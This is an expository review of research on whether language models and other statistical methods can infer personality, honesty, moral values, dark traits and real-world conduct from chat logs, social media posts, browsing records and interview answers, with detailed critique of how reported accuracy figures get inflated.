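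Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort the users into three levels on each trait. The model did better than chance in several cases. For extraversion, its accuracy was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. That improvement is relative, so if the baseline were 33%, the accuracy would be 48%.

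Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* a top accuracy of 61%, with better results for people who had longer histories. Whether 61% is impressive depends on the base rates (the share of users in each level).

In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash led people through 20 short conversations on set questions, and the resulting personality scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.38 to 0.58. With only 33 participants, these estimates are rough, and the true value behind the 0.38 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Participants rated the chatbot's profile as accurate as the questionnaire's, at about 4 out of 5 for each. Such approval does not validate the chatbot's profile, because the two profiles often differed and people still found both convincing.

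### Training a language model on interviews

The highest recent figures come from combining the two approaches. Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini by training it further on interviews paired with the correct questionnaire scores. On people outside the training group, its predictions correlated up to 0.72 with self-rated conscientiousness and 0.63 with agreeableness. Ridge regression on embeddings reached 0.57 and 0.53. These correlations are far above the averages in the Facebook meta-analyses.

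Zhu and colleagues pooled five groups of people when they calculated accuracy, so their figures may partly reflect differences between the groups. The interviews came from separate studies of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Each study had its own questions, so a transcript shows which group the speaker belonged to. Suppose that two equally large groups differ by one point in average conscientiousness, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. A model that identified only the group would achieve a correlation of 0.45, even though it would give every firefighter the same score.

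One of their own checks fits that explanation. Their ridge regression scored 0.58 for conscientiousness when trained on only 82 people, but 0.48 when trained on 414. A model should struggle to learn subtle signs of personality from 82 people, but it can easily learn group membership. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the drop could instead come from keeping the penalty *λ* fixed rather than tuning it. Testing the model within each group, or on a sixth study, would help settle the matter.

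The newest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini, dates from August 2025. Stronger models have appeared since and may extract more from the same text, but they cannot recover what a person never wrote down.

### Choices that inflate accuracy

Tuning on the test group is the easiest mistake to make. A developer might try 20 useless models on the same 100 people and report the best one. Each model's correlation will differ from zero by chance, typically by about 0.1, and if the models are independent, the best of the 20 will average about 0.19. That is as high as some of the genuine results above. Testing the chosen model on new people would expose the error.

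Testing a model on the same people it was trained on can overstate its accuracy. Markovikj and colleagues (2013) reported correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 for 250 myPersonality users, without separate test data. Schwartz and colleagues (2013) analyzed the language of about 18,000 people from the same source and found correlations of 0.31 to 0.42 when they tested on people left out of training. The studies also used different features, so the test method may not explain the whole gap. Marengo and Montag found no significant effect of using separate test data across all 23 studies, but only six studies lacked it, and their results ranged from below zero to 0.77.

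Accuracy percentages can also be misleading. Panfilova and Turdakov cite a neural network with 89% accuracy for agreeableness. If "accurate" means placing people in the correct half of a bell curve, 89% would require a correlation of about 0.94 between predicted and actual scores. That is higher than the correlation when the same people answer the same questionnaire twice, so uneven categories or a faulty test are more likely explanations than real accuracy.

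In the 2025 interview study, Zhu and colleagues also counted how often a model came within one level of the correct level on a scale of low, moderate and high. One model did so every time for three traits, but so would a program that always answered "moderate", and agreement beyond chance was close to zero.

A weak baseline can also make ratings look more accurate than they are. Marengo and colleagues calculated that their combined ratings of openness had 72% less squared error than random guessing. The same ratings correlated 0.20 with self-reports, which means the two shared 4% of their variance. Random guesses are often far off, so almost any cautious rating beats them. It would be fairer to compare the ratings with giving everyone the average score.

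Some researchers also report correlations corrected for measurement error in the questionnaire, dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For agreeableness, Marengo and colleagues had a raw correlation of 0.14 and a questionnaire reliability of 0.32, which gave a corrected correlation of 0.24. The corrected figure is a legitimate estimate of how closely the ratings track the trait itself, but a buyer can't fairly compare it with another product's raw figure.

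### Why ratings can agree and still be wrong

Marengo and colleagues measured, on the same people, how consistently an LLM repeats its answers, how closely it agrees with other LLMs, and how accurate it is. The three results differ greatly, so answers that are repeatable and match those of other LLMs may still be inaccurate.

| Trait | Gemini, same posts rated again | Gemini and GPT-4o | One year's posts and the next | Combined ratings and self-report |
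|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Gemini's ratings of agreeableness were the most repeatable of all, but the combined ratings for that trait were among the least accurate. The questionnaire's low reliability (0.32) explains part of this, although a perfect measure of agreeableness could still have reached a correlation of about 0.57 with the questionnaire scores.

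Repeating a prompt and averaging the answers reduces random variation, but not errors that the model makes every time. Two models can also share an error, because companies train them on similar text. Suppose two models meant to rate agreeableness respond mainly to how cheerful someone's posts sound. If each model's ratings correlate 0.9 with cheerfulness, and cheerfulness correlates 0.2 with agreeableness, the models will correlate 0.81 with each other and only 0.18 with agreeableness. Their ratings could also stay stable from year to year without measuring agreeableness, since a person may write cheerful posts for years.

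The interviews are a second example. Zhu and colleagues found that three LLMs agreed most about neuroticism, at 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement). An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), reports that none of those models' neuroticism ratings correlated above 0.15 with self-reports. A parent who gets the same worrying answer about a babysitter from three chatbots therefore doesn't have three independent opinions. Averaging across models still helps, as Wright and colleagues found, because it cancels the errors the models don't share.

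### Why agreeableness is hard to read

Agreeableness had the lowest accuracy in both meta-analyses. The differences between traits are modest, however, and some newer studies reverse the order.

| Study and material | Agreeableness | Most accurate trait |
|---|---|---|
| Azucar and colleagues, social media | 0.29 | Extraversion, 0.40 |
| Marengo and Montag, Facebook | 0.28 | Extraversion, 0.39 |
| Marengo and colleagues, Facebook posts rated by LLMs | 0.14 | Extraversion, 0.23 |
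| Matšenas and colleagues, guided chats | 0.38 | Extraversion, 0.58 |
| Peters and colleagues, probing chatbot | 0.36 | Neuroticism, 0.55 |
| Peters and colleagues, ordinary assistant | 0.20 | Agreeableness, 0.20 |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026), fine-tuned on interviews | 0.63 | Conscientiousness, 0.72 |

The figures for Peters and colleagues average two groups of participants. According to Desmarais, agreeableness was also one of the easier traits to infer from the ChatGPT logs that Cögendez and colleagues collected. The interview result is less certain, because the groups were pooled and because an earlier version of that analysis, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), found agreeableness consistently difficult to infer.

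Agreeableness is hard to infer from social media, most likely because it leaves few public traces. Extraverts post and comment more, so a model can detect extraversion from simple counts. Agreeable people let arguments drop, forgive late repayments and listen to friends, but these acts may never appear on a profile. Most people are also fairly polite when acquaintances can read what they write, so there is less difference for a model to detect.

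A model may then rely on tone. In a neural network that Panfilova and Turdakov trained on posts from VK, a Russian social network, features for joy, sadness and anger were among the most influential in predicting agreeableness. Tone is some evidence of how a person treats others, but a very kind person who is grieving may write sad posts. The self-reported scores used to train and test a model may also be biased, since people may want to appear kind when they describe themselves. Matšenas and colleagues suggest that this pressure affects conversations and questionnaires differently.

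Direct questions can reveal things that a profile doesn't show. Matšenas and colleagues, for example, asked about the last time someone had wanted help or a favour. In the study by Peters and colleagues, the correlation for agreeableness was 0.47 among participants who had a natural conversation with the probing chatbot, but 0.25 among those who used the same chatbot however they liked. This accuracy comes from interviewing people, which a parent can do with a babysitter without collecting any digital traces.

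## Testing scores for honesty, fairness, kindness and dark traits

Agreeableness is only a rough stand-in for moral character, so the accuracy of Big Five scores does not show whether a model can estimate honesty or fairness. Far fewer researchers have tested those traits directly. Pang, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2019) did so in *The language of character strengths*, comparing what 4,423 people wrote on Twitter with how they rated their own character.

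### Honesty, fairness and kindness on Twitter

The participants had signed up on a University of Pennsylvania website about happiness. They answered 240 questions, ten on each of 24 "character strengths". These include honesty, fairness, kindness, forgiveness and modesty, but also some with little moral content, such as humour and love of learning. Pang and colleagues downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets per person, about 3.9 million in all, and measured how much each person wrote about 2,000 topics. They entered these measurements into a ridge regression with age and sex, and tested it on people left out of training.

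The median correlation between predicted and self-rated strengths was 0.28. The five moral strengths in the table all fell in the lower half of the ranking.

| Strength | Correlation with self-rating | Reliability of self-rating | Corrected correlation | Shared variance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love of learning | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 31% |
| Spirituality | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 29% |
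| Kindness | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 9% |
| Honesty | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Modesty | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Forgiveness | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Fairness | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 4% |

The last two columns correct for random error in the questionnaire. Such error has nothing to do with people's tweets, so it adds spread to the scores that no model could predict, and this lowers the observed correlation. For honesty, the correction is:

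*r*(corrected) = *r*(observed) / √reliability = 0.22 / √0.74 ≈ 0.26

Measurement error therefore explains little of the weak result for honesty. The formula rightly does not correct for the model's own errors, because anyone who uses the score gets those errors too. It also does not correct for consistent bias. The reliability figure here measures how well a person's ten answers agree with one another, so someone who exaggerates their honesty in all ten will still look reliable.

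If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 means that someone in the top half on predicted honesty has about a 57% chance of being in the top half on self-rated honesty. Participants rated their honesty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The 10% with the highest predicted honesty would rate themselves about 4.2 on average, and the 10% with the lowest about 3.8. The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.37 points, compared with about 0.38 if it had predicted the average score for everyone.

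The model looks better when compared with human judges. Its honesty scores matched people's self-ratings about as closely as a single acquaintance's ratings did in the study by Helzer and colleagues. It did better on kindness than acquaintances did on compassion, but worse than they did on fairness. But the two studies used different questionnaires, and only the model had the advantage of training on self-ratings.

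Pang and colleagues tried several values of the ridge penalty on each test group and kept the one that worked best there, which inflates the correlations. The inflation is probably small, because they tuned only one setting and each test group had more than 400 people. They report that using tweets improved prediction significantly over age and sex alone for every character strength except fairness and judgement.

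For fairness, they list a correlation of 0.38 from age and sex, compared with 0.18 from the full model. The 0.38 is hard to accept because they list an average error of 0.48 points for the same prediction, and giving everyone the average fairness score would miss by less than 0.4. They also list an average error of 0.80 for hope, which is far too large for that strength but would fit spirituality, where self-ratings vary much more. Some of the age-and-sex figures may therefore be listed beside the wrong strengths. If so, the comparison can't show whether tweets reveal anything about fairness that age and sex don't.

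### What the honesty score responds to

Pang and colleagues also looked for words associated with each strength after removing what it shared with the other 23. People who rated themselves as kinder wrote "sorry to hear", sent hugs and mentioned raising money. More surprisingly, people who rated themselves as more honest wrote more about themselves, sleep and tiredness, and swore more.

One explanation is that the questionnaire counts authenticity as part of honesty, so a high score may partly reflect a habit of saying what one feels. If so, a service that marks babysitters down for swearing could be penalising some of the candidates who describe themselves as most honest. But removing the effects of the other strengths can distort the results. Bravery, for example, was associated with aggressive language, and the researchers suggest this was because they had removed the effects of kindness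 and love, which usually accompany it.

People who rate themselves well on one of the 24 strengths tend to rate themselves well on the others. This general tendency accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers, and honesty correlated 0.66 with it. People who rated themselves well overall wrote "love", "our" and "blessed" more often, and used "I", angry words and hedges such as "probably" less often. Swearing is therefore a sign of low self-ratings overall but, once this tendency is controlled for, of high self-rated honesty.

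A model could reach its accuracy for honesty without detecting honesty. If its predictions correlated 0.33 with the general tendency and had no other connection with honesty, they would still correlate 0.22 with self-rated honesty (0.66 × 0.33). Pang and colleagues trained their models on the full score for each strength, so their result doesn't rule this out. They think the general tendency reflects a positive outlook, because it was strongest in the strengths most closely linked to life satisfaction, such as gratitude and hope. They concede that it could also come from the questionnaire, because agreeing with a question never lowered the score. In either case, a model could give someone a high honesty score because they are cheerful.

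### Moral values from browsing and phone use

Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours*, used traces less revealing than tweets, which at least contain a person's own words. They paid 7,633 American adults for a month's access to records from either a computer or a phone. The records showed which sites people visited and, on phones, which apps they used, but not what they read or wrote there.

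The participants answered a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A second questionnaire covered general values, including benevolence. Both record what people consider important, so they measure moral opinions rather than character.

For each concern, the researchers divided people into a high and a low half and trained a model to tell the halves apart. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model would rank a random person from the high half above a random person from the low half, so guessing would score 50%. The best models reached 62% for care, 58% for fairness, 63% for loyalty, 66% for authority and 67% for purity, but only 56% for benevolence. The models reached 90% for sex and 71% for age.

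Other traits were also hard to predict, however. The model scored 60% on income, 59% on education and 60% on political orientation, or 70% when it only had to separate Democrats from Republicans. A model may do well on sex because many sites and apps attract mainly men or mainly women, whereas few attract mainly fair-minded people.

If scores follow a bell curve, 58% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 and 62% to about 0.27. These equal the Twitter correlations for fairness and kindness, though the traces and questionnaires were different. Using people's words doesn't seem to make predictions of values much more accurate either. Kalimeri and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Chen and colleagues that predicted broad groups of values from the language of social media posts with 56% to 61% accuracy.

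The most useful signals give some idea of what the models had learned. Using a Bible app was linked to high concern for purity, visiting the petition site change.org to concern for care and fairness, and using a pizza chain's app to lower concern for care. The first two are reasonable signs of religious and political interests, but the pizza app link may only reflect age or chance.

Mori and Haruno (2020) tested a much smaller group for a wider range of traits. According to Neuroscience News' *Social Media Information Can Predict a Wide Range of Personality Traits*, they gave 239 Twitter users (average age 22) tests that produced 52 scores. Their models could predict 23 of these, with correlations of around 0.25. They predicted empathy, for example, from features such as the numbers of tweets and likes. The timing of people's tweets was related to social value orientation, the preference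 about dividing resources that best predicted generosity in economic games.

The average correlation of 0.25 may overstate the models' accuracy if it covers only the scores they predicted successfully. With 239 people and a threshold strict enough to account for 52 tests, a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to count as a success. Including the 29 scores that the models failed to predict would lower the average.

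### Dark traits

A buyer who wants to avoid harmful people may care more about who is callous or manipulative than about who is especially kind. Most research on this question covers the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In an early study, Sumner, Byers and colleagues (2012) compared the questionnaire answers of 2,927 Twitter users with their profiles and language. They found some reliable relationships but concluded that their models might be unsuitable for judging individuals.

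Later studies produced positive results for some traits. In *The Dark Side of Facebook* (2014), Garcia and Sikström measured the meaning of 304 people's status updates and used it to predict their self-reported personality. The updates predicted psychopathy and narcissism, and people high in these traits wrote odder and more negative posts. Machiavellianism is not on the list of traits the updates predicted, which would make sense if successful manipulators take care over how they appear. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) used Twitter posts, patterns of use and profile pictures, and reported that their model could predict the dark triad in people whose data was not used to train it.

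Narcissism may be the easiest of the three to find, because wanting to be admired gives people a reason to post. PsyPost's *AI is surprisingly good at predicting narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles* describes a study by Härtel and colleagues, but people are expected to promote themselves on LinkedIn. Narcissism is also the dark trait least related to dishonesty in the ordinary sense, since a vain person may keep all their promises.

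A recent study attracted headlines about AI detecting psychopaths. Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of model on 266 Facebook users, as StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) reports. They turned each person's 15 most recent updates into 144 features, including age and sex. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, had the smallest errors for all three traits and clearly beat the other models in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ordinary linear regression did badly.

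Ordinary regression is easy to beat here because, with 144 features and so few people, it fits a great deal of noise. In a textbook case with about 240 people in training and features that carry no information, its typical error on new people would be about 60% larger than the error from giving everyone the average score. A useful result would show how much the random forest improved on that average. The headline goes well beyond the evidence, because StudyFinds reports only how the models compared with each other and notes that the error figures have no meaning as absolute measures of accuracy.

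Leberecht and colleagues may have analyzed the same people as Garcia and Sikström's earlier Facebook study. They reused data that other researchers had collected from 304 volunteers, and Garcia and Sikström's study also had 304 participants. If so, the newer result is a second analysis rather than an independent replication.

Machiavellianism again differed from the other traits in that the models relied most on age and sex to predict it, whereas almost all the information about psychopathy came from language. Two people of the same age and sex would therefore tend to get similar Machiavellianism scores even if one was far more manipulative.

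*Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), by Aldo Cerulli and colleagues, examined nearly 57,000 Reddit comments from 114 people who had completed personality questionnaires. Sadistic and psychopathic tendencies were associated with openly toxic language, while other dark traits showed up more subtly. Estimates of people's dark traits based on the text were not significantly related to their questionnaire scores, according to PsyPost's *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence that anyone could reliably infer dark traits from online discussions. However, a study of 114 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about four times in ten. The result counts against strong claims for these scores, but it is compatible with links as weak as the one Pang and colleagues found for honesty.

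The same kind of language can also be linked to a dark trait in one study and to honesty in another. In *Does Facebook activity reveal your dark side?*, an analysis of 130 people, those who used "I" and similar words more often scored higher on Machiavellianism. In the Twitter study, such words correlated with self-rated honesty once the influence of the other strengths was removed. Leberecht and colleagues found that swearing was among the strongest signals of psychopathy, but it also correlated with honesty in the Twitter study.

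Scores also depend on the kind of post. *Are Dark Traits behind Bright Facebook Posts?* (Schmer-Galunder, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) found that Facebook status updates scored higher on the dark traits than private posts did, but were also more positive in tone. If the same person can look more narcissistic in a status update than in a private post, the score partly reflects which kind of post the model was given.

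### Why moral traits are harder to infer

The results are probably weak mainly because moral conduct is often private. Pang and colleagues suggest that some strengths show on social media while others stay hidden. People who love learning tweet about books, and religious people tweet about church, but someone who returns extra change or refuses to pass on gossip has nothing obvious to post. The differences between strengths support this explanation. All the strengths were tested with the same people, tweets and type of questionnaire, so a general fault in any of these could not easily explain why love of learning reached 0.51 and fairness only 0.18. Reliability doesn't explain the differences either, because the forgiveness scale was more reliable than the one for love of learning, but forgiveness was much harder to predict.

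Honesty also shows most clearly under temptation. Thielmann and colleagues found that Honesty-Humility was related to generosity mainly in games where one player could exploit another. Most tweets involve no such opportunity. Posts about football and the weather could come equally well from an honest person or from someone who would steal if nobody was watching, and collecting more of them would not help to tell the two apart. Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that people usually express their morals subtly, and strongly only in particular circumstances. This explanation is harder to test with the existing studies, because none of them separated posts written under temptation from the rest.

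Participants may also have rated themselves too favourably. On average, the Twitter participants gave themselves about 4 out of 5 for honesty and kindness, and slightly more for fairness. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlations would not change. But if dishonest people exaggerate more than honest ones, the two groups' scores move closer together, and the model is trained to identify people who claim to be honest. Confidential self-ratings do predict cheating in experiments, however, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole result.

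Recruitment may also have reduced the variation in honesty among participants. Of the 11,400 volunteers who met the earlier conditions, about 3,400 did not provide a valid Twitter name, and Pang and colleagues suggest that honest people may have been more likely to give a real one. Having fewer dishonest people in the sample would make honesty harder to predict. It would also leave unclear how the model would score dishonest people, whom a buyer most wants to detect.

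People may be the wrong judges of their own character. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire argued that people know their own anxiety better than their friends do, but that friends are better judges of traits that affect a person's self-esteem. Her evidence for the second claim concerned intelligence and creativity, not morality. Replacing self-ratings of honesty with a friend's rating could make matters worse, since acquaintances barely agree with one another about how honest someone is. Averaging the ratings of many acquaintances would be a better test. If tweets predicted that average much better than they predict self-ratings, the weakness would lie in the questionnaire. Otherwise, there would be more reason to think that the relevant conduct is hidden.

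### Averages over large groups

Defenders of these scores can accept these criticisms and still see a use for the scores in studying populations. Pang and colleagues suggest using tweets to measure the character strengths of large populations cheaply and without long questionnaires. Neuroscience News similarly argues that Mori and Haruno's method is too weak to describe an individual precisely but could be informative with enough people. Sumner and colleagues suggested tracking whether antisocial traits are becoming more or less common in a population.

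A prediction of one person's self-rated honesty is typically wrong by almost half a point. If the errors are random and independent, averaging over 10,000 people reduces the error to about 0.005 points. The scores could then detect a difference in average self-rated honesty between two cities, even though they are nearly useless for judging one person, such as a potential babysitter.

However, a weak score also shrinks real differences. If people in one city rated their honesty 0.1 points higher than people in another, and honesty affected tweets the same way in both, then with a correlation of 0.22 the average predicted scores would differ by only 0.22² × 0.1, or about 0.005 points. With 10,000 people in each city, researchers could still detect this difference, because it would be about three times its typical random error.

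A researcher who found that two cities' predicted honesty scores differed by 0.005 points could not be sure that honesty was the cause. Any local habit that changed the predictions by that amount would produce the same result, and collecting more data would not remove its effect. People in one city might swear more because of the local dialect, or write more about being tired because they have longer commutes. Pang and colleagues advise against using their findings to estimate character in new samples until someone has replicated them. Most of their participants were well-educated Americans who had chosen to visit a website about happiness. Before comparing cities, a researcher would need to give the questionnaire to a sample in each city and check that people with the same self-rated honesty receive the same predicted score.

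## Testing whether traces predict what people do

A model trained on honesty questionnaires learns to predict how people describe themselves, whereas a parent or employer wants to know how they will act. On Twitter, predicted honesty correlated 0.22 with self-rated honesty. Heck and colleagues' estimates imply that self-rated Honesty-Humility correlates about 0.25 with not cheating for money. If tweets carry no other information about cheating, the expected correlation between predicted honesty and not cheating is:

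0.22 × 0.25 = 0.055

This figure is rough because the two studies used different questionnaires, but it amounts to 0.3% of the variance. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the score has about a 52% chance of being in the more honest half. A study would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a weak link.

Without the calculation's assumption, those two correlations would be compatible with almost any correlation between tweets and conduct, from −0.89 to nearly 1. So researchers have to compare traces with conduct directly.

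### Why training on conduct may work better

A developer who trains a model on conduct instead of questionnaire answers can use predictors of conduct that are unrelated to how people describe themselves. Suppose one feature of people's posts correlates 0.22 with self-rated honesty and 0.055 with honest conduct. A second feature, such as how often someone posts at three in the morning, is unrelated to both the first feature and self-rated honesty, but correlates 0.15 with honest conduct. A model trained on the questionnaire would give no weight to the second feature, so its predictions would correlate 0.055 with honest conduct. A model trained on conduct would use both features, and its predictions would correlate √(0.055² + 0.15²), or about 0.16, almost three times as much.

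Training a model on what people do, rather than on their questionnaire answers, avoids copying their flattering views of themselves. But accurate predictions are then weaker evidence that the model has detected a moral trait, since it may be relying on income, age or opportunity. Records of conduct are also harder to collect than questionnaire answers, so most studies of this kind are small or use records that a business already keeps.

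### Tweets and technical fouls

Professional sport provides public records of rule-breaking. In *Using the Language of elite athletes to predict their personality*, Levitin, Zan Ger and colleagues (2025) estimated the Big Five traits of 252 NBA players from their tweets. They then used those estimates to predict how prone each player was to technical fouls, which referees usually call for unsporting behaviour such as abusing an official. The predictions correlated at 0.18 with the players' technical-foul records.

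This is one of the few results that connect ordinary posts with conduct that someone else recorded, but the connection is weak. The two measures share about 3% of their variance, and with 252 players the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.30. Reducing each player's tweets to five personality scores discards anything else in them that might predict fouls, but it also lowers the risk of fitting the model to chance patterns in such a small group.

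Neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness contributed most to the predictions, which suggests that the predictions reflected temper and self-control. Shouting at a referee is done openly and involves little deceit, so whether a player pretends to have been fouled would be a closer test of honesty.

Players' words may also reflect a passing mood. In *Predicting In-game Actions From the Language of NBA Players*, Oved, Feder and Reichart used pre-game interviews to predict how a player would depart from his own average. A lasting trait cannot easily explain such departures, because it affects the average too. Anyone who finds a link between words and conduct therefore needs to check that it persists before calling it character.

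### Cooperation when people have a reason to fake

In *Revival of the Cover Letter?*, Kecht, Kurschilgen and Strobel tested whether a written self-description predicts cooperation better than a questionnaire does. They recruited 400 people through the Technical University of Munich and analysed the 296 who were native German speakers and had followed the instructions.

Participants first played a public goods game in groups of four. Each received 20 points and chose how many to put into a shared project, and every point in the project paid 0.4 points to each of the four players. A player's payoff was therefore

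20 − *g* + 0.4*G*

where *g* is the player's own contribution and *G* is the group's total. If everyone contributes all 20 points, each player ends up with 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute fully, that player gets 44. Contributing helps the group at a cost to the contributor, so the researchers used contributions in this game as their measure of cooperativeness.

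Everyone then wrote roughly 3,000 characters about themselves and answered a ten-question Big Five test. Beforehand, about a quarter of the participants learned that a committee would use the text, the test and a further task to pick the most cooperative 40%, who would each receive €10. This gave them, like job applicants, a reason to appear cooperative.

Kecht and colleagues trained six kinds of model on word counts from the self-descriptions and six on the Big Five answers, using only people who had not heard about the bonus. Each model predicted whether someone had contributed more than the median. The researchers measured accuracy separately for cooperative and uncooperative people and averaged the two figures, so guessing would score 50%.

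| Average accuracy of six models | No bonus | Bonus for seeming cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from self-descriptions | 58% | 52% |
| Big Five answers | 58% | 38% |

With the bonus, three of the six text models did significantly better than the matching Big Five models, but none of the six did significantly better than guessing. The three did better than the Big Five models because the questionnaire had become misleading. One Big Five model labelled 72% of the less cooperative people as cooperative, but only 36% of the more cooperative ones. Selfish players may have exaggerated more to get the bonus, although the two groups' average answers to the questions the models used did not differ significantly.

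The text models' 58% may be partly luck. Kecht and colleagues began with 97 word measures and kept the nine that correlated with contributions at the 10% significance level. Even if none of the 97 were really connected with cooperation, about ten would be expected to pass that test by chance. They also chose the nine using everyone in the no-bonus group, including the people on whom they later tested the models. The text models scored close to 50% in the bonus group, which was not used to choose the measures. Faking may explain the drop, but the original pattern may also never have been real. The evidence for the questionnaire was stronger at this stage, since four of its ten questions passed the same test when about one would be expected to pass by chance.

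### Judging cheating from a paragraph

Kim found a more encouraging result in a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, *Text-Based Unethical Behavior Forecasting*. In a mobile laboratory in Pittsburgh, 195 adults did the matrix task, earning $0.25 for each number puzzle they claimed to have solved. Kim checked their claims using secretly coded worksheets. On average, people claimed 1.87 more puzzles than they had solved, worth about 47 cents.

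The participants also imagined applying for their dream job and answered one interview question about either a mistake they had made or a dilemma they had faced at work. The answers averaged 76 words. About 15 students who had never met the participants read each answer and rated the writer's moral character from 1 to 5. The table shows how these ratings and the participants' self-ratings correlated with how much the participants cheated.

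| Measure | Correlation with cheating |
|---|---|
| Strangers' ratings, both questions together | −0.28 |
| Strangers' ratings, mistake question | −0.41 |
| Strangers' ratings, dilemma question | −0.24 |
| Self-rated conscientiousness | −0.17 |
| Self-rated guilt proneness | −0.10 |
| Self-rated Honesty-Humility | −0.05 |

Good solvers had less opportunity to cheat, but the strangers' ratings still predicted cheating after Kim controlled for how many puzzles each person had solved. A short text can therefore contain information about conduct that an honesty questionnaire misses. This supports the case for training models on conduct rather than on questionnaire answers, because these people's Honesty-Humility answers were almost unrelated to whether they cheated.

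When Kim repeated the exercise with employed adults, the questionnaire predicted misconduct at work better than strangers' ratings did. Self-rated Honesty-Humility correlated at −0.28 with misconduct, while strangers' ratings correlated at between −0.16 and −0.23. This time, however, Kim measured misconduct by the workers' own admissions. Someone who admits to being greedy in one questionnaire may be more willing to admit to stealing in the next, which favours self-ratings. The way misconduct was measured may therefore explain why the questionnaire did better.

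Kim's raters also missed some clues and misread others. In answers about a mistake, both angry and sad language were associated with more unethical behaviour, but the raters gave lower ratings only for angry language. In answers about a dilemma, the raters thought better of people who used words such as "they" and "she", although those people behaved worse in two of three studies.

A model trained on conduct might correct such errors. *Predicting unethical behavior from interview responses* (Wang, 2019), an MIT master's thesis, compared machine learning models with human judges who read the same answers. The models explained some of the variation in unethical behaviour that the judges' ratings did not. This suggests a model could add to human judgement, but doesn't show that it could replace it.

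### The missing experiments

The participants in these experiments wrote their texts because researchers asked them to. Kim chose the questions to bring out guilt and concern for others, whereas people write most posts and chatbot requests for other reasons. A babysitter's answer about a mistake she made at work may be informative about her character even if her holiday photos are not.

Almost no studies have tested whether people's existing posts, likes or chatbot conversations predict cheating, giving or helping with real money at stake. Mori and Haruno's Twitter study came close by linking tweet timing to social value orientation, which is a preference rather than an act. The evidence from chatbot logs so far concerns traits measured by questionnaire.

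Researchers could run the missing experiment by asking volunteers to share their chat history and then giving them a cheating task. This would not be especially expensive, since €5 prizes for 3,200 people, the sample size required in Heck and colleagues' simulations, would cost at most €16,000. Finding that many people willing to share their chats would be harder, and those who agreed might be unusually open or honest.

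### Facebook pages and job performance

Employers look at applicants' social media pages hoping to learn how they will behave at work. Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Social Media for Selection?*. Recruiters rated the Facebook pages of 416 college students applying for full-time jobs, and the researchers later followed up with the students in their new jobs. The recruiters' ratings had correlations of −0.13 to −0.04 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, so students whose pages were rated higher did not tend to get better performance ratings. The recruiters' ratings also did not predict who left the job, and they did not improve on predictions from ability tests and personality questionnaires.

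This study tested recruiters' judgement, and a model trained on the same pages and outcomes might have found something they overlooked. Job performance is also only loosely related to character, since an honest person may be bad at the job. But the result is direct evidence against the idea that an employer can learn how well someone will work by skimming their profile.

Asking applicants relevant questions seems to work better than examining their Facebook pages. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports an average correlation of 0.24 between computer-scored interviews and outcomes in five organisations. The interviews were designed to assess skills needed at work, whereas applicants made their Facebook pages for friends.

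### Predicting who will repay

Because lenders already record who pays, they have tested traces on far more people than psychologists have. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) analysed about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that sent an invoice with the goods and gave customers 14 days to pay. They counted a purchase as a default if the customer still hadn't paid after three reminders and the shop passed the debt to a collection agency.

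The researchers used ten facts that the shop could record when someone visited or registered, such as the type of device, the email provider and the time of day. A model using only these facts had a 69.6% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid. The chance was 68.3% with only a conventional credit score and 73.6% with both. In repeated tests on customers left out of training, the figure for the ten facts fell only slightly, to 68.8%.

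*When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) tested whether the text of loan requests on Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, could predict default. Of 19,446 funded loans, 35% ended in default. Predictions from the text alone scored 66.7% on the same measure of accuracy, against 70.7% for predictions from financial and demographic information, and combining the two improved the predictions. "Reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in requests for loans that borrowers repaid, while "god" was twice as likely to appear in requests for loans that ended in default.

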